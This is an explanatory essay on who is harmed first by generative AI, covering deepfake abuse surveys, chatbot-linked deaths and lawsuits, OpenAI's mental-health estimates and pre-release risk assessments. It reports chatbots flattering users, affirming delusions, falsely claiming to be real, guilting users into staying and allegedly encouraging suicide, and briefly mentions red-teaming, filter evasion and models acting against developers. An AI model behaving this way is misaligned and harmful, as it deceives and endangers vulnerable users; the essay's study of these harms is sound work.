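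The gap may exist because the survey counted threats to release an image as abuse, along with making or sharing one. A man could therefore count as a victim without anyone having seen a picture of him. For threats to explain the whole gap, at least 63 percent of the male victims would have had to receive a threat and nothing else, even if no woman had. The combined rates don't show whether this happened, but a breakdown of the three acts by sex would.

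Many of the threats may be sextortion, in which a criminal demands money or more images to keep a picture private. Researchers at Monash University in Melbourne interviewed victims and perpetrators and found that perpetrators targeted men for money, for humour or to humiliate them, while those who wanted to harm, control or sexualise someone often targeted women (Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*). Sextortion would fit both kinds of evidence, because the blackmailer has to tell the man about the picture, so he can report it in a survey, but the picture never reaches a public website.

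The size of the gap is a problem for this explanation. In another survey by the same researchers, 15.7 percent of men and 13.2 percent of women had at some time been threatened with the release of intimate images, a ratio of about 1.2, compared with 2.7 in the RMIT survey. For the explanation to hold, sextortion with AI images would have to be much more skewed towards men than sextortion in general. This could be true, because a criminal who can fake a nude no longer has to persuade a man to send one, but there are no figures to confirm it.

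A third possibility is that more women than men never learn of the pictures. Nicola Henry, who led the survey, said the true scale may be greater for this reason, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026). If all male victims knew and 63 percent of female victims did not, the real rates for men and women would be equal. That is believable, since many women in the Telegram channels and the Reddit stories seem not to have known.

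Victims' not knowing cannot explain the whole difference, though. For women to make up 81 percent of all victims, as they did in the Grok pictures, about 43 percent of all women would have to be victims, most of them without knowing it. No other evidence suggests so high a figure. The results may also differ partly because some studies count pictures and others count people. Ten actresses can appear in thousands of videos, which makes women's share of the pictures larger than their share of the victims. But the parliamentary audits counted each person only once and still found very few men.

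Some of the men may also have given false answers. A market research company recruited the participants from its online panels, according to *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026), which describes a companion paper apparently based on the same 7,231 people. Some members of such panels click through without reading, and even a few of them can distort estimates of rare events. If the true rate were 3 percent for both sexes, and 7 percent of the other men and 1 percent of the other women ticked "yes" by mistake or for fun, the survey would have found about 10 percent of men and 4 percent of women, almost exactly what it did find.

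Nobody has shown that men answered so carelessly. But men, younger people and people with disabilities were more likely to report being victims, and in the companion paper the same groups were also more likely to admit making or sharing such images. People who tick every box would produce this pattern, but so would friends who send each other fake nudes as a joke, which was the most common reason people gave for sharing them. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by adding questions about things that cannot have happened and excluding anyone who reports them.

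Perpetrators' answers give some support to the idea that many men really are targets. Among those who said they had shared images, 56 percent had shared one of a man and 41 percent one of a woman, Hedrih reports. These answers come from the same panel, so they could have the same errors. They also leave out professional blackmailers abroad, who are unlikely to fill in surveys for a market research company.

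The surveys and the image counts also cover different populations. The RMIT survey covered only what had happened to adults since they turned 18, so it left out earlier abuse at school, like the cases in Almendralejo. The audits covered politicians, who have many enemies and admirers they have never met. Each result could be right about its own group. The survey therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that schoolgirls and female politicians are the main targets in their own settings, though the difference in populations would not explain why ordinary men report more abuse than ordinary women.

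The finding that women suffer worse effects is easier to trust because it appeared before AI images were common. A 2020 survey of 2,054 Australians found that men and women experienced image-based abuse about equally often, but women were more than twice as likely to fear for their safety (RMIT University's *Study charts rising trend of image-based sexual abuse*). Careless answers could exaggerate this difference too, since a man who invented the abuse would have no fear to report. Still, a threat from a former partner who knows where a woman lives is plausibly more frightening than a demand from a blackmailer overseas.

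A confident forecast in 2022 that women and girls would make up most victims of the new image generators would score very well if judged against the parliamentary audits, and very badly if judged against the RMIT survey. Anyone making such a forecast now would need to specify whether it concerns adults or children, whether a threat counts, and whether a woman counts as a victim if she never finds out about the images.

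## 2016 to 2026: chatbots, from abused strangers to dependent users

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenage girl, on Twitter. Tay picked up phrases from the people who wrote to it, and trolls used this to make it post racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. One post used a sexual slur against the game developer Zoë Quinn, whom online mobs had harassed since 2014. Quinn replied that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

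*“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) excerpts a post by Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research arm. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* quotes another passage, in which Lee says that Microsoft cannot fully predict misuse without learning from mistakes. That may be true of the trolls' method, but the victims were easier to predict because Twitter's trolls already attacked women and minorities. Tay probably did not cause a first harm, though, since the trolls could post the same insults from their own accounts.

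In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people talked to it in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Asia Business Daily's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* reports that some users sexually harassed the chatbot and that its replies disparaged sexual minorities and disabled people.

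The best-documented victims were people whose private messages Scatter Lab had used to train the bot. Verdict reports that the company was accused of taking 9.4 billion messages by 600,000 people from its other apps without permission, and that the data included information on 200,000 children under 14. One of those apps analyzed a couple's messages to judge how fond they were of each other, so a woman whose boyfriend uploaded their conversations could have her messages used without ever having heard of the company. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900). A Seoul court ruled in a class action in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the ruling as under appeal.

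### A chatbot with a woman's name and address

James Florence, of Plymouth, Massachusetts, stalked more than a dozen women over 16 years. He knew them personally, and two were minors when he began. In the US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admits to a campaign against one of them from January 2014 to September 2024.

Towards the end, Florence began using generative AI. He made fake pornographic pictures of his victims and programmed chatbots to talk to strangers on social media, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty*. The Guardian reported from the court papers that the chatbots impersonated a university professor and invited men to her home address for sex. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

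Florence had done much of this by hand for years. He impersonated and abused women through more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to the US Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women*. A chatbot lets a stalker pose as a woman in conversation without typing every reply himself, so he can deceive any number of men at once, even while he is asleep. This looks like the start of a first harm, but a single case does not show that it is widespread, and nobody seems to have counted the others.

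A forecaster could have predicted from earlier cases that the victim would be a woman the attacker knew. The people harmed in the rest of this history are harder to predict, because most of them chose to talk to the chatbot and nobody set out to hurt them.

### A helpline replaced by a program

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, told its helpline staff that the helpline would close, and promoted a chatbot called Tessa. On 29 May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, which is dangerous for many people with these illnesses. The charity withdrew the bot the next day.

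Researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance and tested the program on about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Afterwards, the women who used it worried less about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. Cass, the company that ran the bot, then added generative AI, and the charity and the researchers said they had not known about the change. The trial had therefore tested a different product from the one Maxwell used.

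No one has documented an injury from Tessa, so it is better described as a near miss. It was also easy to forecast, because almost everyone who looked for help on the charity's website was likely to have an eating disorder or to be worried about one. Any bad dietary advice would therefore reach the people it could hurt most.

### Two deaths that journalists reported

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a health researcher with two young children, who had become extremely anxious about climate change. For six weeks he had confided in "Eliza", a chatbot character on the app Chai. His widow showed the newspaper messages in which the character said it loved him and seemed to encourage his suicidal thoughts. She believes he would still be alive if he hadn't used the chatbot. She may be right, but he was already in distress when he started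 using it, and no one can tell from the messages what he would have done otherwise. Chai's makers responded by adding a notice about crisis services.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had never fully recovered from a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created for Messenger. Reuters, which saw the messages, reported in August 2025 that the chatbot had flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that Billie was real and given him an address in New York. He fell in the dark while hurrying to catch a train and died three days later.

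The connection is easier to see here because Wongbandue was going to an address the chatbot had generated. He was also more vulnerable than most users. Most healthy men would not have believed the messages, and one who did might have only wasted an afternoon. Meta could not have known that Wongbandue in particular would go, but some users of a service as large as Messenger are bound to be cognitively impaired.

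### What the courts have decided

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. She alleged that the app was defective and had caused the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that they are. Conway declined for the time being to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app counted as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

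Garcia and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so she never had to prove her case. That October, she and three other families permanently dropped their suits against the company, and it filed for bankruptcy the same month. By then it had stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its bots, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

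Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI, alleging that its bots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce this behaviour. But Oberoi tested the bots after the company added safeguards, and the conversations in the suit date from 2025.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI could have cut off such conversations automatically, as it did when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to.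 OpenAI denies causing his death and replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal before he used it. Both sides' accounts of the messages could be true, because a program can recommend a crisis line in one reply and give a harmful answer in another.

In February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes the original petition for grouping the cases, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers describe the first eight. Five concern deaths. The median age of the eight users is 28 or 31, because the petition gives one man's age as both 26 and 32. Only two were under 18, so a forecast that named only minors would have missed the other six. These cases are not a random sample, however, since lawyers choose which to take and families have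 to find the conversations first.

Later plaintiffs include a man with bipolar disorder (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*) and the parents of a woman with epilepsy who, they allege, died after following ChatGPT's advice about her treatment (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, announced another suit that October over the death of a 15-year-old.

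In one of the 12 grouped cases, ChatGPT user Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The family alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If that is right, Adams was harmed because of her son's conversations with a chatbot, but he had not used it as a weapon against her, so she fits neither of the usual categories of victim. A forecast of user harm should therefore also consider the people who live with the user.

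The grouped cases were still at an early stage in August 2026, when a judge chose the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly allege the company made unfounded claims about safety. Moen reports that by 25 October no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

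### How a conversation can go wrong

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, is one of the plaintiffs whose conversations are best documented, because he gave them to The New York Times. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was.

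The length of such a conversation matters because a chatbot produces each reply by continuing the text so far. At the start, that text is mostly the developer's hidden instructions and the user's question. After thousands of messages, it is mostly the user's idea and the chatbot's praise for it, which makes more praise likely. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, the company says it is working to prevent this.

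Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update cannot explain Adam Raine's death, which came two weeks earlier, but milder flattery was already a known problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In its experiments, participants who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the model's answers as better and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason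 to keep some of the flattery.

Memory can carry the problem from one conversation to the next. When a product stores details about its users, a new chat is no longer a fresh start, and the replies can seem to come from someone who knows them well. The plaintiffs' lawyers list memory among the features they say made people dependent. But memory could also protect users. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to respond appropriately to someone who mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another, which it can do only if it keeps some record of the first.

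Many products also simulate affection. Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted models to seem more or less eager for a relationship and randomly assigned several thousand people to them. The models that seemed moderately eager produced the most attachment, but after a month of conversations the participants' mental and social wellbeing had not measurably improved. A team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies discouraged users from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty.

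Finally, no other person is present in the conversation. A friend who listened to Brooks for 300 hours would have got tired, disagreed or phoned his family. Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which had not seen the earlier conversation and replied that the discovery was almost certainly not real.

Of the three conditions in routine activity theory, only the absence of a guardian applies here. State attorneys general accuse OpenAI of manipulating users to build dependency, which comes close to describing a motivated offender, but the motive would be to keep customers, not to hurt them. The users also came to the product themselves, so it makes little sense to ask what made them attractive targets.

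### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI published the first estimates by a large developer of how many of its users seemed to be in trouble. The shares of users below come from Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* and OpenAI's own announcement. The last column shows the number of people each share represents, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI claimed at the time.

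| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. For suicide, OpenAI counted users who explicitly indicated planning or intent. It used "unhealthy attachment" to mean a bond with ChatGPT that interfered with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The same user can appear in more than one row.

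These are signs in text, not diagnoses. Many of the 560,000 may not think anything is wrong, though Windows Central describes them as people who turn to the bot for mental health help. Rare conditions are also hard to count. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, those mistakes alone would produce a figure of 0.05 percent, most of the 0.07 percent in the first row. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers a lot.

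The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. A large US government survey found that about 1.4 percent of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. If those people discussed it with ChatGPT in five or six weeks of the year, about 0.15 percent of users would do so in an average week, even if the product had no effect on them. The estimates are more useful as a measure of exposure. They suggest that more than a million suicidal people will use a chatbot with 800 million users each week. If one reply in a thousand were bad, more than a thousand of them would receive one.

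OpenAI released the estimates with an update that it said reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Experts who compared the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o, the model in the first eight lawsuits, found smaller improvements of 39 to 52 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company chose difficult test cases, so the error rates do not show how often ordinary users get bad replies.

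### Do chatbots make people worse?

People who are lonely or ill may use chatbots more, or chatbots may make people lonelier or more ill. Most surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations. Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and found that the odds of at least moderate depression were about 30 percent higher among those who used generative AI every day. The link was strongest between the ages of 45 and 64, which does not fit the idea that this is mainly a problem for young people. But the survey would give the same result if AI harmed nobody and depressed people were slightly more likely to use it every day, for example 12.6 percent of them compared with 10 percent of everyone else.

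Randomized trials can give better evidence of cause than surveys. Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. These assignments made only modest differences. The people who chose to spend the most time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of time, so this finding, like a survey's, cannot establish that heavy use was the cause. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. People who tended to become strongly attached to others were lonelier at the end, which suggests that temperament matters as well as diagnosis.

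A trial of this size provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. At OpenAI's rate, fewer than one of the 981 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Doctors' records are a better source for such cases, though they have no comparison group either. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. They probably missed many others, because doctors record a patient's chatbot use only if it comes up.

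A harmful effect of chatbots is most plausible for delusions. Someone who believes that their neighbours are spying on them usually meets people who doubt it, and a chatbot that agrees removes that check. But someone in the early stages of psychosis might also plausibly start talking to a chatbot all night because they are already unwell. Both could happen to the same person, each making the other worse.

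Whether distress leads people to chatbots or chatbot use causes distress matters less than one might expect for predicting who is harmed first. If lonely people use chatbots twice as much as others, they will be over-represented among the first victims even if an hour of conversation is equally risky for everyone. Young people are also exposed. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 percent had tried an AI companion, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. The direction of cause matters a great deal to developers, because it affects what they should change. If people arrive already in crisis, the product needs to respond to them better, but if long use brings on the crisis, the product may need to make it easier for them to stop.

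Many users report that chatbots help them. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3 percent said that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. These volunteers were describing their own past, so the figure is no more reliable than a widow's belief that a chatbot killed her husband, but it deserves equal consideration. Heinz and colleagues (2025) provide firmer evidence. They tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, on 210 adults with depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, those who used it had improved more than those on a waiting list. People at risk of an eating disorder, the group that Tessa had endangered, also improved. Staff read Therabot's conversations and could step in, a safeguard that ordinary products seldom offer.

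Some of the people harmed had no known mental illness. Brooks had no history of it, according to The New York Times. A person can be at risk of a first psychotic episode without having any diagnosis. A developer could not have identified Brooks by asking new users about their medical history, but it might have noticed that he was suddenly spending 14 hours a day with the product.

### Who had foreseen it

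Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing users' statements as questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it for months and knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that short contact with ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

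The delusion Weizenbaum had in mind was the belief that the program understood people. This is much milder than psychosis, though modern readers can easily take his warning as a forecast of cases like Brooks's. He was right that people confide in machines and that they need not be ill to do so. But he did not say how many would be harmed, and a warning about "quite normal people" does not help anyone decide whom to protect first.

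Before it released Tay, Microsoft had more specific evidence of who was most likely to become dependent on chatbots, although these users looked like satisfied customers. It had launched another chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. The New York Times reported the next year that people turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart, had lost a job or felt low, and often told it that they loved it. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes this report and notes that some coverage in 2016 described XiaoIce as the nicer bot.

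The most specific official warning came from Italy, whose data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika on 2 February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said the app could affect people's moods and so increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and it criticised the lack of age checks. La Libre's report of the Belgian death came eight weeks later, and Sewell Setzer died a year after that. Østergaard added another group in August 2023, when he asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. OpenAI mentioned emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card a year later.

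The Italian authority named the groups at risk in advance and had the power to act. But it gave no probability or date, and "emotional fragility" is vague enough to describe almost anyone after they have been harmed. It also dealt only with Replika, while the best-known deaths involved other apps. In 2025 it fined Replika's maker €5 million, mostly over how it handled data and checked users' ages.

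Restricting a product can also hurt people who already depend on it. Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play in the same month as the Italian order, possibly because of it. Many users described the change as losing a partner, and the moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services.

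## 2019 to 2026: attempts to foresee harm before release

Italy's data protection authority had to judge Replika from outside the company, years after its launch. A developer can study a model for months before anyone else has it, and since 2019 several developers have published descriptions of what they expected to go wrong. To be a forecast of harm, such a document would have to name the groups at risk and give probabilities. It helps those groups only if the developer also changes the release.

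OpenAI wrote most of the best-known attempts to foresee harm before release. It often changed its releases, but when it presented GPT-2, DALL-E 2, Voice Engine, GPT-4o and Sora 2, it gave no probability that any group would be harmed.

### GPT-2 and the fear of propaganda

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller one.

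The list covers what attackers might produce, but not whom they would hurt. The closest thing to a named group is "the public at large", who OpenAI thought would have to become more sceptical of text online. The renewed concern about disinformation is unsurprising, since three of the post's seven authors had worked on the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and Rebecca Crootof, who had just lost her bet on political deepfakes, commented on a draft.

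*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases. Before releasing the second size, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how soon others would build something as good, and whether anyone was already misusing the first. In November 2019 it released the largest version and reported no strong evidence of misuse. This was a weak check, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the smaller versions on their own computers.

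OpenAI ran GPT-3, the next model, on its own servers, so it could see what people did with it. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse OpenAI had feared with what happened, probably more candidly than any developer had before. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. It had designed its rules and detection mainly for risks such as political propaganda, but it also found abuse that it had not anticipated or had expected to be rarer, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies.

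The same expectation had led OpenAI to limit the length of GPT-3's output, because propagandists had previously written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to think that short posts promoting misleading material might be the greater risk. OpenAI could learn this because its original expectation was specific enough to test. But the company still classified misuse by purpose, and did not say who had received the medical spam, though many of the recipients were presumably ill.

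Some of OpenAI's later reports describe victims. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) recounts a scam that often targeted American men in their forties with medical jobs, whom the scammers approached by replying to their posts about golf. A forecaster could hardly have named so specific a group in advance, but might have named well-paid people who post about their hobbies. The case also shows that a developer can sometimes learn about targets who never signed up for its product, because the scammers use the product to write to them.

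### DALL-E 2 and the competitors

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI previewed in April 2022, makes and edits pictures from written descriptions. In February, the company had invited 23 outside researchers to red-team it, or look for flaws by trying to make it misbehave. One of their main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI agreed and began with about 400 people.

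When OpenAI launched DALL·E 2, it also published a document on risks and limitations that was much more specific about victims than the GPT-2 announcement. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* quotes a passage on harm to "individuals and groups" through stereotypes, erasure and indignity. Fawzi's newsletter issue on the launch, *DALL·E 2*, lists harassment and exploitation among the document's headings. OpenAI's examples under that heading were photographs edited to add or remove a hijab, put meat on a vegetarian's plate, or show someone holding hands with a person who was not their spouse. An attacker would need to know the victim to think of most of these. OpenAI had therefore foreseen harm by people who know their victims, which occurred in many later cases, although its examples were milder than what happened.

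OpenAI removed sexual pictures from the training data partly because they could lead to disproportionate harm to women, then found that the model produced fewer images of women overall. Later in 2022, it tried to correct the model's stereotypes. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a change to how the system handles requests for a person, such as a firefighter, that mention neither race nor gender. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, researchers noticed that the system seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to people's requests. The change dealt with how the model depicted groups but did not address harassment.

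The preview let OpenAI check its expectations. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that users had made more than 3 million pictures by mid-May. The company had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of those that people downloaded or shared, and its reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flags as violations. The figures are reassuring about the users OpenAI had chosen, but these were mostly its own staff, academics and artists, so the figures could not be used to predict what teenage boys would do with the same tool.

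According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, the company opened the product to more people in July, as it gained confidence in its safeguards. It had blocked uploads of realistic faces but began allowing them in September.

OpenAI's risk document warned that even if the preview did no harm, it might encourage others to invest in similar technology. Within months, in August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, though it is unclear how much DALL-E 2 influenced this. Stability AI had also planned a staged release, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the company first gave people access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of his colleagues were eager to release because others were already catching up.

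A developer can forecast harm from its own product or from the capability in general, and the likely victims can differ. OpenAI's restrictions could protect people only from DALL-E 2, but the girls whose classmates made fake nudes of them were exposed to image generators in general. When a company has the first version of a new capability, forecasting harm from the capability in general is more useful to everyone else.

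### Voice Engine, GPT-4o and Sora 2

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, and said it would not release the tool widely yet. A few partners could use it if they had the speaker's consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. The company wrote that the risks were especially pressing in an election year. It advised banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and suggested that any wider release include a "no-go" list to block copies of prominent people's voices.

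The advice to banks was useful because a particular group learned what to do before the harm arrived. The no-go list would have protected Joe Biden, whose cloned voice had been used in calls to New Hampshire voters two months earlier, but not a teenager whose voice a scammer copied to frighten her grandparents. It is impossible to tell whether holding the product back prevented harm. ElevenLabs had been selling a similar service for more than a year, so criminals did not need Voice Engine.

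OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after releasing the text version. Most of the new material concerned speech. *OpenAI model safety, societal impact* (2024), a blog post about the card, quotes a passage reporting that red-teamers got the model to repeat false information aloud and worried that an emotional delivery would make the information more persuasive.

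The card also had a section on emotional reliance. OpenAI had seen early testers write as if they had a bond with the model, including one who mentioned their "last day together". The company thought that users might come to need less human contact, and that a model that remembered details about them could make them dependent. OpenAI thus anticipated some of the mechanisms that families later described in lawsuits. But the section mentioned lonely people as possible beneficiaries, and it did not identify people prone to delusions or suicidal thoughts as being at risk. OpenAI also expected voice to matter most, whereas Allan Brooks and Adam Raine typed their messages.

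OpenAI promised to study emotional reliance further, and did so in the randomized trial with MIT. Few warnings in system cards have led to an experiment of that size, but the results appeared in March 2025, too late to affect the release. In October 2025, 14 months after raising the subject, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

OpenAI published the Sora 2 system card in September 2025, when it released the product. The company identified the use of people's likenesses without consent as a new risk and restricted the release in response. It required consent to depict living people, admitted users by invitation, and blocked uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. In OpenAI's tests, the safeguards stopped 98.4 percent of attempts to make sexual videos using a person's likeness.

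This figure is the share of attempts that succeeded in a set of test requests chosen by OpenAI, not the probability that someone is harmed. If users made 100,000 similar attempts, about 1,600 would succeed. The number of victims therefore depends on how many attempts people make, which OpenAI did not estimate. Its tests also sorted videos by content, such as nudity, violence or extremism, so a video of Robin Williams telling a joke would pass all of them even though it could hurt his daughter.

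### Grok and the image tools of 2026

xAI seems to have published no comparable assessment of Grok's image tools before the abuse of December 2025. In December 2024 it introduced an image model, Aurora, with a blog post that advertised realistic portraits and the ability to edit users' pictures. Its risk management framework of August 2025 dealt with two broad dangers, malicious use and loss of control, and under malicious use it concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks. The company's terms of use did forbid pornographic depictions of real people, so somebody there had thought of the harm. In May 2025, journalists had also reported that users were asking Grok in public replies to remove women's clothes. xAI did not need an elaborate method to predict the victims seven months later. It could have read the replies.

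OpenAI continued to publish system cards for its image tools. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, describes a mode that can search the web while making a picture. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, the new version keeps more of a picture's details when users edit it and lets them share prompts. OpenAI writes in the introduction that the safeguards have the same foundations as the previous version's, with additions for "new risks that emerge as models become more capable", but does not say there what those risks are or who faces them.

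Building on earlier safeguards is sensible, but a forecaster should look closely at what has changed. A tool that can search the web might find source material by itself, so an attacker would need only a name. A picture that keeps more of the original photograph could more easily convince people who know the victim, and users who share prompts could spread wording that gets past the filters. OpenAI may have dealt with all three risks, but they show how a forecaster can use a list of new features to identify who might be harmed.

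### Why the main frameworks look elsewhere

Large developers make careful predictions before release, but mostly about disasters. Their main safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they must do if a model has them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets thresholds for a few abilities and tests new models against them. It must judge the safeguards sufficient before releasing a model that reaches the "high" threshold.

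OpenAI lists chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks and model autonomy as subjects of these tests in an entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which companies describe their safety practices. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover much the same risks. The worry about autonomy is that a model might act against its developers' wishes and that they could not stop it.

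Since April 2025, OpenAI has used five criteria to decide which abilities to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, $893 million, would have to be more than 200 times as large to qualify. The harm from synthetic intimate imagery is plausible, measurable and hard to remedy, since victims can rarely recover every copy, but it does not meet OpenAI's definition of severe.

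The companies' main reason is that they can correct most harms after release, while a catastrophe may leave no second chance. Brundage also told Vox that there was much nobody could predict, so it was "valuable to get in contact with reality". The lack of a second chance is a good reason to test for catastrophes before release. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and a company that waited for the first case would learn of its mistake too late to prevent those deaths.

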